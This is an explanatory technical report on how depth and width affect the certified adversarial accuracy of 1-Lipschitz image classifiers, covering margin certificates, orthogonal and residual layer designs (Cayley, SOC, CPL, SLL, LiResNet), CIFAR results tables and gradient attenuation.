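# How depth and width affect the certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz residual networks

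## What is certified, and how 1-Lipschitz residual networks are built

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this very well, but for most of them, a short computation can find a change to the image that alters the prediction and is too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They have proposed many defences, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that a defence usually works against the attacks of its day and then fails against a stronger or better-tuned one.

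Some researchers therefore turned to certificates. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a given radius changes the network's prediction for a particular image. One popular method, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports that it needs 100,000 extra runs of the network per image for an error rate of 0.1%. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a certificate that holds with certainty, from a single run. Hu and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way in less than a minute.

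### The margin certificate

Distance here means ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. It is the largest factor by which F can stretch a distance. A 1-Lipschitz network has a constant of at most 1, so its scores never move further than its input does.

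The certificate follows in a few lines. Suppose class a has the highest score on image x, with a lead of m over the runner-up. This lead is the margin. Now add a perturbation δ. The score vector moves by a distance of at most ‖δ‖. The most damaging movement lowers the score of a by some amount t and raises the score of a rival by the same t. That movement has length √2·t and removes 2t from the lead, so the lead shrinks by at most √2 times the distance moved. The prediction stands as long as √2·‖δ‖ is smaller than m, which gives

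certified radius = m / √2,

or m / (√2·L) for a network with constant L. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the rule in this form and built a training method on it.

If a 1-Lipschitz network gives an image scores of 0.90 for the top class and 0.50 for the next, the margin is 0.40 and the certified radius is 0.40/1.414, or 0.283. Papers usually report results at radii of 36/255 (0.141), 72/255 (0.282), 108/255 (0.424) and 1, so this image just passes at 72/255 and fails at 108/255. It would need a margin of 1.414 to pass at radius 1. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 10 would need a margin of 4 to reach a radius of 0.283. Dividing all its scores by 10 makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions or certificates, so networks of both kinds can appear in one comparison.

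The fractions have a denominator of 255 because 8-bit colour values run from 0 to 255 before they are rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. A perturbation of size 36/255 can change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image by about two thirds of a level each. Certifying against even these small perturbations is hard.

A certificate concerns only the stability of a prediction, and Brau and colleagues stress that a confidently wrong prediction can still have a valid certificate. The standard measure, certified accuracy, is therefore the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. It also appears in papers as verified-robust accuracy (VRA) or certified robust accuracy (CRA).

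Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. The derivation assumed that the scores move in the worst possible way, which may never happen near that image. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because an image classified correctly under one attack may be misclassified under another. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports 58.4% certified accuracy and 69.2% accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 network at 36/255, so the network's true robust accuracy lies between those figures. A network with standard training had 0.0% certified accuracy and 31.9% accuracy under attack, although its clean accuracy, measured without perturbation, was 85.7%, compared with 77.0% for the certified network.

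So certified accuracy can rise either because the network becomes more robust or because the proof becomes tighter and captures more of the robustness the network already had. Much of the dispute about depth is over which of the two is happening.

### From single layers to a whole network

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is intractable in general, but an upper bound is easy to compute. If one layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch distances by at most L₁·L₂. For two functions whose outputs the network adds, Tsuzuku and colleagues give the bound L₁ + L₂. Common activation functions have constant 1, including ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and MinMax, which groups values into pairs and sorts each pair.

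If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the whole network is too, regardless of depth. Otherwise, the bound can grow quickly with depth. For example, twenty layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 each give a bound of 6.7, which divides every certified radius by 6.7.

The product can also be far higher than the true constant. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the product is 4. Together, though, they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The gap between the bound and the true constant is the slack. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) describes the product bound as conservative for this family of networks and extends LipSDP, a tighter alternative that bounds the constant of the whole network by solving a convex optimization problem. According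 to Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, existing solvers do not scale well to deep learning on large datasets, and in practice nearly everyone in this line of work uses the product bound.

The Lipschitz constant of a single linear layer Wx + b is the spectral norm ‖W‖. This is the largest singular value of the matrix W, or the largest factor by which W can multiply the length of a vector. A convolution is also a linear layer, but its matrix is too large to write down. On a 16 × 16 grid with 512 channels, it has about 17 billion entries, most of them zero.

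Power iteration estimates a layer's spectral norm without forming its matrix W. It starts with a random vector u of length 1, then repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose and rescales the result to length 1. Each round turns u further toward the directions that the layer stretches most, so ‖Wu‖ approaches the spectral norm. For a layer that doubles the first of two coordinates and leaves the second unchanged, starting midway between the axes gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. The estimates converge more slowly when the two largest singular values are close.

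The weights change little between training steps, so one round per step is enough if the program keeps u from the previous step. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) do this in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, then run 100 rounds per layer before they certify anything. The extra rounds are needed because the estimates approach the true value from below, as in the example, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

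### Orthogonal layers and the CPL and SLL blocks

The most obvious way to make a linear layer 1-Lipschitz is to divide the weight matrix W by its spectral norm. This sets the largest singular value to 1 but can leave the others tiny, so the layer shrinks vectors in most directions. An orthogonal layer avoids this because its matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so all its singular values equal 1 and it preserves the length of every vector, including gradients during backpropagation.

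Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal by itself, so designers compute W from free parameters. Take any square matrix V and form A = V − Vᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Two recipes turn A into an orthogonal matrix:

- the Cayley transform, W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)
- the matrix exponential, W = exp(A), orthogonal because exp(A)ᵀ·exp(A) = exp(−A)·exp(A) = I

The first gives Cayley layers, and the second gives skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC). A third construction, BCOP, orthogonalizes small matrices with an iterative algorithm and composes them into a convolution. All three require extra computation. Cayley layers need a matrix inverse, and Araujo and colleagues count 6 to 12 convolutions per SOC layer during both training and inference.

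None of these is a residual layer. A residual block returns its input plus a learned correction, and Meunier and colleagues found a correction that makes the sum 1-Lipschitz. Their convex potential layer (CPL) computes

z = x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

with σ the ReLU function. The case of a single neuron shows what it does. With W a row vector wᵀ of length 1 and b = 0, inputs on one side of a plane stay put, and the block reflects inputs on the other side across the plane. It folds space along the plane. Folding a sheet of paper never moves two points on it further apart, and it does not here either.

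With many neurons the argument needs derivatives. Wherever the block is differentiable, its Jacobian is

J = I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀDW,

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU and a 0 for every inactive one. For a vector v of length 1, vᵀWᵀDWv is the sum of the squared active entries of Wv, which lies between 0 and ‖W‖². The eigenvalues of WᵀDW lie in the same range, and those of J between −1 and 1. Since J is symmetric, it cannot lengthen any vector. A straight line between two inputs passes through finitely many regions on which the block is linear, and none of them stretches it, so the block is 1-Lipschitz.

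Meunier and colleagues derived the formula differently, as one step of gradient descent on a convex function, using the largest step size that guarantees no two points move farther apart. Unlike an orthogonal layer, the block can shorten vectors or even map a direction to zero, because the eigenvalues of J can take any value from −1 to 1, including 0.

CPL divides the contribution of every neuron by the same number. Araujo and colleagues replaced that number with a diagonal matrix T, one entry per neuron, and call the result an SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL):

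z = x − 2WᵀT⁻¹σ(Wx + b), with Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ.

The network learns the positive numbers qᵢ as extra parameters. Araujo and colleagues write W where this formula has Wᵀ, but the layer is the same. They prove that the layer is 1-Lipschitz for any diagonal T such that T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue. CPL is the special case in which every diagonal entry of T equals ‖W‖².

For example, if one neuron has the weight vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 0.1), CPL divides both contributions by 1, so the second neuron has almost no effect. SLL divides the first by 1 and the second by 0.01, so both neurons produce a full fold. SLL also needs no power iteration, because T is computed directly from the weights.

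The proof for SLL covers ReLU, tanh and sigmoid but not MinMax, so CPL and SLL networks use ReLU. The original SLL implementation added 0.000001 to qᵢ in the denominator to stabilize training, but this voided the guarantee. An October 2023 erratum corrects this, for instance by using a ratio of exponentials.

### The linear residual block and Lipschitz regularization

Hu and colleagues took a simpler route to a residual network. Their linear residual block is

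z = x + Conv(x),

with no activation inside the correction. The activation, MinMax, comes after the block. Because the sum of two linear maps is linear, the whole block equals a single convolution: add 1 to the centre of the kernel wherever a channel feeds into itself. Power iteration on that convolution gives the constant of the block itself, where the rule for sums would give only 1 + K, with K the constant of the correction. The published network, LiResNet, also multiplies the correction by a learned factor per channel and divides it by the square root of the number of blocks, which keeps everything linear.

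An ordinary convolution could represent the same map without the "+ x", but Hu and colleagues say the term changes training. The block starts from its input and learns a change to it, and gradients propagate better through a stack of such blocks.

Nothing in the formula keeps the constant of this block at 1. LiResNet relies on Lipschitz regularization, in which the computed bound enters the loss and training itself holds it down. The method comes from Leino and colleagues, whose GloRo networks (for "globally robust") have one additional output that stands for "not certified". Its score is

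f⊥(x) = maxᵢ≠ⱼ [ fᵢ(x) + ε·Kⱼᵢ ],

where j is the predicted class, ε the target radius, and Kⱼᵢ a bound on how fast the lead of class j over class i can change. The expression charges the whole possible loss of lead to the rival's score. If fⱼ still exceeds f⊥, no rival can overtake within ε and the prediction is certified. Training then uses an ordinary classification loss in which the additional class is never the right answer. The network can lower this loss by widening its margins or by reducing its Lipschitz bound, and gradient descent works on both.

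GloRo computes Kⱼᵢ by multiplying the Lipschitz bound for all layers before the last by ‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖, the distance between the last-layer weight vectors of classes j and i. The general rule instead multiplies by √2 times the last layer's spectral norm, which is never smaller than this distance, so GloRo's certificate is at least as good.

A single Lipschitz constant for the entire input space can, in principle, certify as many points as local constants can, even though an image's certificate depends only on its neighbourhood. Leino and colleagues prove that whenever local constants certify a finite set of points for one classifier, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on those points and certifies all of them with its global constant. They concede that training may not find this classifier.

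### Sizes, datasets and the puzzle

In this report, depth is the number of blocks in the main body of the network, and width is the number of channels in each block. Hu and colleagues name their networks by depth and width, so 12L512W has 12 linear residual blocks with 512 channels each. Depth does not include the stem, which turns the image into a 16 × 16 grid of features, or the neck and head, which turn the features into scores. Older plain networks have names like 6C2F, for six convolutional and two fully connected layers.

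CPL and SLL networks come in four sizes, S, M, L and XL, which have 20, 30, 90 and 120 convolutional blocks with 45, 60, 60 and 70 channels, respectively. Each network then has between 7 and 15 fully connected blocks, whose width also increases with network size, from 2,048 to 4,096 features. Because both depth and width increase from S to XL, comparing these two sizes cannot separate the effect of depth from that of width.

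Parameter counts are also a poor guide to depth. A 3 × 3 convolution with W input and W output channels has 9W² weights, so doubling the depth doubles the weights in the main body, while doubling the width quadruples them. The XL networks have 236 million parameters, compared with 49 million for 12L512W. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the XL networks' many wide fully connected layers, which have little to do with the number of convolutions.

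Nearly all the experiments use four collections of labelled photographs:

- CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of everyday objects and animals, at 32 × 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 × 64 pixels.
- ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and the certified networks take its images at 224 × 224 pixels.

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the number of classes grows. When Hu and colleagues moved from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000, a standard network lost about 10 points of clean accuracy, while a certified one lost about 30 points each of clean accuracy and of certified accuracy at radius 1. Comparing certified accuracy across datasets therefore tells us little.

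Residual connections made it possible to train much deeper ordinary image classifiers, and clean accuracy rose with them, but certified accuracy did not rise in the same way. Hu and colleagues note that several papers reported lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for residual networks than for plain convolutional ones.

This is surprising because a deeper network can always copy a shallower one. A linear residual block passes its input on unchanged when its correction is zero, and the MinMax after it then changes nothing because the pairs are already in order. A CPL block also passes its input on unchanged when its bias is low enough to keep every ReLU at zero. Such a block has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, so it leaves the network's bound unchanged. The best network with 20 blocks must therefore certify at least as many training images as the best network with 10. If the extra blocks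 bring no gain on test images, then training fails to find a better network, the design does not contain one, or the gain on training images does not carry over to new ones.

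## Results from 2019 to 2022: more layers brought little or no certified accuracy

Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) introduced the BCOP layer in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* and tested it in a small network with four convolutions, three fully connected layers and about 2.5 million parameters. The network reached 72.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Certified accuracies below are for this radius unless stated otherwise.

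At this scale a bigger network was clearly better. A smaller version, with two convolutions and 215,000 parameters, certified 50.0%. A network with three fully connected layers also certified 50.0% despite having 5.3 million parameters, so parameter count alone does not explain the gap. Training the convolutions mattered too. When Li and colleagues froze them at their starting values and trained only the fully connected layers, the larger network certified 27.5%, less than the smaller one's 36.4%.

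Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, trained the same four-convolution network with Cayley layers and got 59.2% certified accuracy, against 58.3% for BCOP in their own runs. With three times as many channels, 5 × 5 kernels and the same number of layers, the network reached 61.1% with Cayley layers and 60.6% with BCOP. Both gains are about 2 points, but they combine the effects of width and kernel size.

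These two papers also give the best measure of how much results vary between runs. Both teams repeated their main experiment five times. The standard deviation of certified accuracy was 0.17 points for BCOP in the first paper and 0.36 for Cayley layers in the second. At 0.36, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a gap of less than 1 point between two networks, each trained once, could easily be due to chance. Certified accuracy can also rise while clean accuracy falls. Trockman and Kolter gained 0.8 points of certified accuracy and lost 1 point of clean accuracy just by holding the network to a Lipschitz bound of 0.85 instead of 1.

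### The LipConvnet series: 5 to 40 layers

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions*, tested the effect of depth with a series of plain networks called LipConvnet-n, which have n convolutions, MinMax activations and one fully connected layer at the end. The convolutions form five stages, each of which halves the height and width of the feature grid. Going from n to n + 5 adds one convolution to each stage, or about 3 million weights in total. The number of channels grows from 32 in the first stage to 1,024 after the last, in the same pattern for every n, so the series varies depth but not width.

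Singla and Feizi trained the series with SOC and BCOP layers. A follow-up, *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021), added Cayley layers. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Layers | BCOP | Cayley | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.0 (74.3) | 55.9 (72.4) | 59.2 (75.8) |
| 10 | 58.5 (74.5) | 58.0 (74.3) | 60.9 (76.5) |
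| 15 | 57.4 (73.9) | 54.6 (71.9) | 61.4 (76.7) |
| 20 | 52.1 (69.8) | 51.9 (68.9) | 61.9 (76.9) |
| 25 | 49.9 (68.5) | 45.6 (64.0) | 60.2 (75.2) |
| 30 | 43.4 (64.1) | 38.7 (58.8) | 59.1 (74.5) |
| 35 | 41.7 (63.1) | 32.4 (53.6) | 58.5 (73.7) |
| 40 | 38.9 (60.2) | 27.9 (51.3) | 54.4 (71.6) |

With SOC layers, certified accuracy peaks at 20 layers, 2.7 points above the 5-layer network. That rise is well outside the noise, but the last two steps, from 10 to 15 and from 15 to 20 layers, add only half a point each. At 40 layers, certified accuracy is lower than at 5. With BCOP and Cayley layers, it peaks at 10 layers and then collapses. The best BCOP network in the series is not measurably better than the four-convolution network from 2019, and the best Cayley network is slightly worse than Trockman and Kolter's.

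On CIFAR-100, the certified accuracy of the SOC networks is between 27.8% and 29.4% at every depth, while that of BCOP falls from 28.7% at 5 layers to 8.7% at 40. Hu and colleagues also found no gain from depth for these three layer types in their 2023 CIFAR-100 comparison.

Clean accuracy falls along with certified accuracy, so the deep networks are worse classifiers and the drop cannot be due only to looser certificates. The computed Lipschitz bound also barely grows with depth. SOC approximates the matrix exponential with a finite number of terms, but the resulting error raises the bound of a 40-layer network to at most 1.0001.

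A 40-layer network can compute the same function as a 20-layer one if the free parameters of its extra SOC layers are set to zero, but training did not find a 40-layer network even that good. The training recipe may be partly responsible, since Singla and Feizi used the same 200 epochs and learning rates at every depth.

The 40-layer SOC result also looks unreliable. Neither paper reports repeated runs. Their SOC figures agree to within 0.1 points at every depth, much closer than independent runs would, so the follow-up probably evaluated the same trained networks again. Singla and colleagues also tried a small change to the last layer, keeping each class's weight vector at length 1 but no longer requiring the vectors to be orthogonal. This changed certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 1 point or less at the seven other depths, but raised it from 54.4% to 58.3% at 40 layers. With this change,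 the drop from 20 to 40 layers is 3.2 points instead of 7.5.

### A new activation, a new loss and a new layer

Singla and colleagues then changed the activation and the loss. When MinMax swaps two values, it reflects a point in the plane across the diagonal. Their Householder activation reflects the point across a line whose angle the network learns. Like MinMax, it preserves length. The new loss adds certificate regularization, which subtracts a multiple of the certified radius for every correctly classified image. Training therefore keeps widening an image's margin even when it is already large enough that the ordinary loss would stop doing so.

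*LOT* (layer-wise orthogonal training, 2022) kept the LipConvnet design, the Householder activation and the regularized loss, but made the convolutions orthogonal in a different way. The next table gives both sets of results, with clean accuracy in brackets. The CIFAR-100 networks of Singla and colleagues also include the change to the last layer.

| Layers | Singla and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | *LOT*, CIFAR-10 | Singla and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | *LOT*, CIFAR-100 |
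|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.4 (75.3) | 62.1 (76.3) | 33.0 (45.8) | 34.8 (48.4) |
| 10 | 62.6 (76.2) | 63.1 (76.5) | 34.5 (47.1) | 34.8 (48.7) |
| 15 | 63.0 (76.4) | 63.8 (76.9) | 34.5 (47.6) | 34.9 (49.0) |
| 20 | 62.6 (76.3) | 64.3 (77.1) | 34.8 (47.8) | 35.2 (48.8) |
| 25 | 62.0 (75.2) | 64.5 (76.8) | 34.1 (46.9) | 35.2 (48.9) |
| 30 | 60.6 (74.2) | 64.4 (77.1) | 34.2 (46.9) | 35.5 (49.2) |
| 35 | 61.3 (74.3) | 63.6 (76.9) | 33.6 (46.9) | 35.0 (48.3) |
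| 40 | 59.0 (72.6) | 63.5 (76.8) | 32.6 (45.0) | 34.6 (48.3) |

The exact peaks in this table mean little. On CIFAR-10, the networks of Singla and colleagues have about the same accuracy from 10 to 20 layers, as do those of *LOT* from 20 to 30. On CIFAR-100, the *LOT* results vary by less than 1 point across all depths, which could all be noise.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at the best depth is higher than at 5 layers by 2.7 points in the original SOC networks, 2.6 with the new activation and loss, and 2.4 in *LOT*. Going from the best depth to 40 layers lowers it by 7.5, 3.9 and 1.0 points, respectively. So the improvements removed most of the damage from too many layers, but they did not make additional layers more useful. There seem to be two problems. Something spoils the training of very deep networks, and something else limits what depth can contribute even when training goes reasonably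 well.

Better methods could also replace depth. The 5-layer *LOT* network certifies about as many CIFAR-10 images as the best SOC network of 2021, which has 20 layers. At the larger radius of 108/255, a 5-layer network with the new activation and loss certifies 32.4% of images, compared with 31.1% for a 20-layer network without them. Depth still helped at that radius, since the 20-layer network certified 36.0% with the new activation and loss.

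### Early tests of residual connections

None of the networks in the two tables is residual. Li and colleagues left out residual connections because they help mainly by keeping gradients stable, which orthogonal layers already do, and because they are hard to combine with length preservation. Adding the input x to the output f(x) of a 1-Lipschitz layer can double distances. Taking the average, (f(x) + x)/2, prevents this, but if f changes the direction of a vector of length 1, the average is shorter than 1. The averaged block preserves every distance only if f just adds a constant to its input.

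Trockman and Kolter accepted this loss. Their residual blocks compute

g(x) = α·f(x) + (1 − α)·x,

where the network learns α between 0 and 1. This is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is. With α = 1/2, a block that turns a vector by 90° shortens it to 71% of its length.

They built two residual networks this way, a ResNet9 and a WideResNet10-10, and reported that they "were not able to improve certifiable accuracy with ResNets". This is a weaker claim than Hu and colleagues' later summary that residual networks certified fewer images than plain ones, because it is also compatible with a tie.

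The residual networks did well under attack. The WideResNet with Cayley layers had 83.0% clean accuracy and 73.2% accuracy under a strong suite of attacks, compared with 75.3% and 65.1% for the plain network that Trockman and Kolter trained for certification. The comparison is loose because they normalized the inputs only for the residual networks. Still, the residual networks may have been robust in ways that the certificate could not capture.

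Singla and Feizi also trained residual networks, but tested only their clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, not their certified accuracy. With SOC layers, ResNets of 18, 34 and 50 layers reached between 94.2% and 94.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, within 1.1 points of the same networks with ordinary convolutions. The choice of orthogonal layer mattered much less than in the plain series. SOC beat BCOP in clean accuracy by 1.9 points in the 18-layer ResNet and by 11.5 points in the 40-layer LipConvnet. Singla and Feizi conjecture that the gap is smaller in ResNets because the residual connections let gradients flow around the convolutions.

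One early comparison favored residual connections. Li and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 networks from an older certification method, which trains a network to improve a lower bound on its robustness. The residual network had a certified accuracy of 52.0%, and the plain one 50.6%. The early evidence against residual connections was thin and mostly concerned one awkward way of making them 1-Lipschitz.

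### CPL and SLL: residual networks that grew in every direction

CPL and SLL avoid the averaging problem because their corrections make the whole block 1-Lipschitz without scaling the input, but they constrain the shape of the network. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) notes that an SLL layer's output must be the same size as its input, because the layer adds its result to its input. To meet this requirement in CPL, Meunier and colleagues pad the image with channels of zeros. The number of channels then stays the same from block to block, whereas a LipConvnet widens at every stage.

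The largest CPL network, XL, reached 64.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, 1.8 points more than LipConvnet-20 with the new activation and loss. The difference is probably more than noise, but this comparison does not show that depth caused it, even though XL has 120 convolutional blocks, six times as many as LipConvnet-20 has convolutions. Araujo and colleagues report that SLL, built in the same four sizes, outperformed earlier layers, although an error in the public SLL code makes the original figures harder to interpret.

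Depth and width both grow from S to XL, so we cannot tell from the full series how much depth contributed. The step from M to L comes closest to isolating the effect of depth, since the number of convolutional blocks triples while the number of channels stays the same, but the fully connected part also grows.

The fully connected blocks hold almost all the parameters. All 120 convolutional blocks of the XL network, with 70 channels each, hold about 5 million weights if the kernels are 3 × 3, and 15 million if they are 5 × 5. A single fully connected matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs holds 16.8 million. The convolutions therefore account for a few percent of the network's 236 million parameters. Isolating the effect of depth would require keeping the fully connected blocks fixed and varying only the number of convolutional blocks.

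### The price of a few points

The larger networks were an expensive way to raise certified accuracy. These are three of the best-known CIFAR-10 results of the period at 36/255:

| Network | Type | Convolutional layers or blocks | Parameters | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCOP, large version | plain | 4 | 2.5 million | 58.3% |
| LipConvnet-20, SOC with new activation and loss | plain | 20 | about 27 million | 62.6% |
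| CPL XL | residual | 120 | 236 million | 64.4% |

The first step multiplies the parameters by 11 and adds 4.4 points, but part of that gain comes from the new activation and loss, which account for 0.8 points at 20 layers. The second step multiplies the parameters by nearly 9 and adds 1.8 points. Depth also increases training time. On one GPU, an epoch of SOC training on CIFAR-10 took Singla and Feizi 31 seconds with 5 layers, 77 with 20 and 145 with 40. The 40-layer network therefore took almost twice as long per epoch as the 20-layer one and got a worse result.

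In 2022, the evidence for using larger networks was weak. The plain (non-residual) 25-layer *LOT* network certified 64.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the same as CPL XL to within the noise, with about a fifth as many convolutional layers. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, later reported higher certified accuracy on ImageNet with much larger networks, which had 1 to 2 billion parameters and a different architecture.

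## First explanation: gradients shrink on the way through the layers

Backpropagation trains the early layers of a network by sending a gradient from the loss back through the later layers. Each layer multiplies the gradient by the transpose of its Jacobian, the matrix of its derivatives. An ordinary layer can make the gradient longer or shorter. In a 1-Lipschitz layer, no singular value of the Jacobian exceeds 1, so the gradient can shrink or keep its length but cannot grow. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, argued that an expressive 1-Lipschitz network must preserve the gradient's length. Li and colleagues called the shrinking gradient norm attenuation and extended the methods for preventing it to convolutional networks.

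Small losses in gradient length compound across layers. If every layer keeps 95% of the length, 77% is left after 5 layers and 13% after 40. No layer can lengthen the gradient again, because that would require a Lipschitz constant above 1. Each additional layer therefore weakens the gradient that reaches all the layers before it, which could explain why depth did not help.

### Shallow slopes and small certificates

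Slow training is probably a smaller problem than the effect on the certificate. Li and colleagues trained with the Adam optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor hardly changes its steps. But the same Jacobians also determine how steeply the scores change with the input, and the certificate depends on those scores.

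In a two-class classifier with a single 1-Lipschitz score, positive for one class and negative for the other, the certified radius of an image is the absolute value of its score. Brau and colleagues compare this score with the true distance to the decision boundary. That distance has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, so a step of 0.1 directly away from the boundary adds 0.1 to it. If the score rises more slowly, the certified radius is smaller than the true distance. For example, if an image lies at a distance of 1 from the boundary and the score rises with a slope of only 0.13 between the boundary and the image, the certified radius is 0.13, and the image cannot be certified even at 36/255 (about 0.14). Scaling up the score would not help, because the Lipschitz bound would grow with it.

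### Why ReLU cannot preserve gradients

Even with orthogonal weights, the activation functions can shrink the gradient. ReLU has slope 0 for inactive neurons, so it sets their part of the gradient to zero. Anil and colleagues prove that a ReLU network that avoids this loss entirely must compute a linear function.

Suppose that a ReLU network has one output, that every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1, and that the gradient of the output with respect to the input has length 1 almost everywhere. The last layer's weights form a single row w, of length at most 1. Backpropagation starts with w and multiplies each entry wᵢ by the slope dᵢ of the ReLU before it. The earlier layers cannot lengthen the result, so this step must not lose any length either:

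Σᵢ (1 − dᵢ²) · wᵢ² = 0.

No term in the sum is negative, so they must all be zero. Every neuron with a nonzero weight is therefore active for almost every input. A ReLU that is always active doesn't change its input, so the last two layers merge into one linear layer. The same argument then applies to the merged layer and the ReLUs before it, and so on back to the input, so the whole network is linear.

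The proof also covers tanh, sigmoid and any other activation that is applied to each value separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. Such networks cannot represent even the absolute value function |x|, because it has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero but is not linear.

Anil and colleagues concede that many practical tasks do not need a gradient of length 1 everywhere. They therefore tested whether the conflict occurs in ordinary classifiers by training networks on handwritten digits with orthogonal weights and a Lipschitz bound of 10. On the training images, the ReLU network stretched small changes by a factor of about 8 at most, while the network with a length-preserving activation came much closer to 10. As they tightened the bound, more of the ReLU neurons stayed active most of the time. In the worst case, about 10% were active on every image, so they behaved linearly.

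### Activations and weights that preserve length

GroupSort replaces ReLU and extends MinMax from pairs to groups of any size. Sorting only rearranges values, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the length of every vector. Anil and colleagues call it FullSort when a single group contains the whole layer.

MinMax can produce the absolute value that defeats ReLU:

1. Turn x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
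2. Sort the pair, which gives |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2.
3. Divide both by √2 and subtract the smaller from the larger, which gives |x|.

Both linear steps have spectral norm 1, so the network stays within its limit.

The Householder activation of Singla and colleagues generalizes this. They prove that reflections are the only option for an activation that is continuous, piecewise linear and length-preserving. Suppose the activation multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix Q₁ on one side of a plane and by a different one, Q₂, on the other. Continuity requires the two to agree on the plane itself. The matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ then leaves every vector in the plane unchanged, and the only orthogonal matrix that does this, apart from the identity, is the reflection across the plane. Hence

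Q₂ = Q₁(I − 2vvᵀ),

where v is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the plane. For MinMax, v is (1, −1)/√2, and the Householder activation learns v instead.

For the weights, Anil and colleagues show that orthogonality costs nothing if the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. Such a network never uses the directions that a weight matrix shrinks, so raising all the singular values to 1 leaves its function unchanged. They orthogonalize each matrix with an iterative algorithm by Björck and Bowie, whose simplest version replaces W with

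W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

Each round changes a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. In practice, two or three rounds per training step were enough, with 15 or more at the end of training to make the constraint tight.

Dividing W by its spectral norm also allows all the singular values to be 1, but Anil and colleagues found that this rarely happens. Li and colleagues give an example in which training should maximize 2a + b, where a and b are the singular values of a diagonal matrix and neither may exceed 1. The best solution is a = b = 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 from there gives a = 1.2 and b = 1.1, and dividing both by the larger value gives a = 1 and b = 0.92. Repeating this drives b down toward 0.5. Li and colleagues' own experiments used a different version, which rescales the matrix inside the forward pass, but many singular values still fell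 to almost zero.

### Measured gains

Both teams tested activations and weights by estimating Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two collections of images are. It equals the largest difference in average score that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce between the collections, so a 1-Lipschitz network that reaches a higher value gives a better estimate. The best function has gradient length 1 almost everywhere, so this task favours length-preserving networks more than classification does. Anil and colleagues used fully connected networks and images modelled on CIFAR-10, while Li and colleagues used convolutional networks and a different dataset, so only results from the same team are comparable.

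| Weights | Anil and colleagues, ReLU | Anil and colleagues, MinMax | Li and colleagues, ReLU | Li and colleagues, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by spectral norm | 1.12 | 1.62 | 7.06 | 7.39 |
| Orthogonal | 1.39 | 2.08 | 8.28 | 9.91 |

In both experiments, the two changes together gained more than the sum of their separate gains. This fits the explanation well, since a component that shrinks the gradient can reduce the benefit of another that preserves it.

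Anil and colleagues also varied depth on the artificial task of fitting a high-dimensional cone with slope 1, where a perfect fit scores 1. In 512 dimensions, going from depth 3 to depth 7 raised the score from 0.46 to 0.49 for ReLU networks and from 0.72 to 0.88 for MinMax networks. Here depth helped much more when the activation preserved gradients. But FullSort scored 1.00 at depth 3, so the right activation could also make the additional layers unnecessary. FullSort was harder to train on real data. With orthogonal weights, its error on handwritten digits was 2.06%, compared with 1.25% for MinMax and 1.54% for ReLU.

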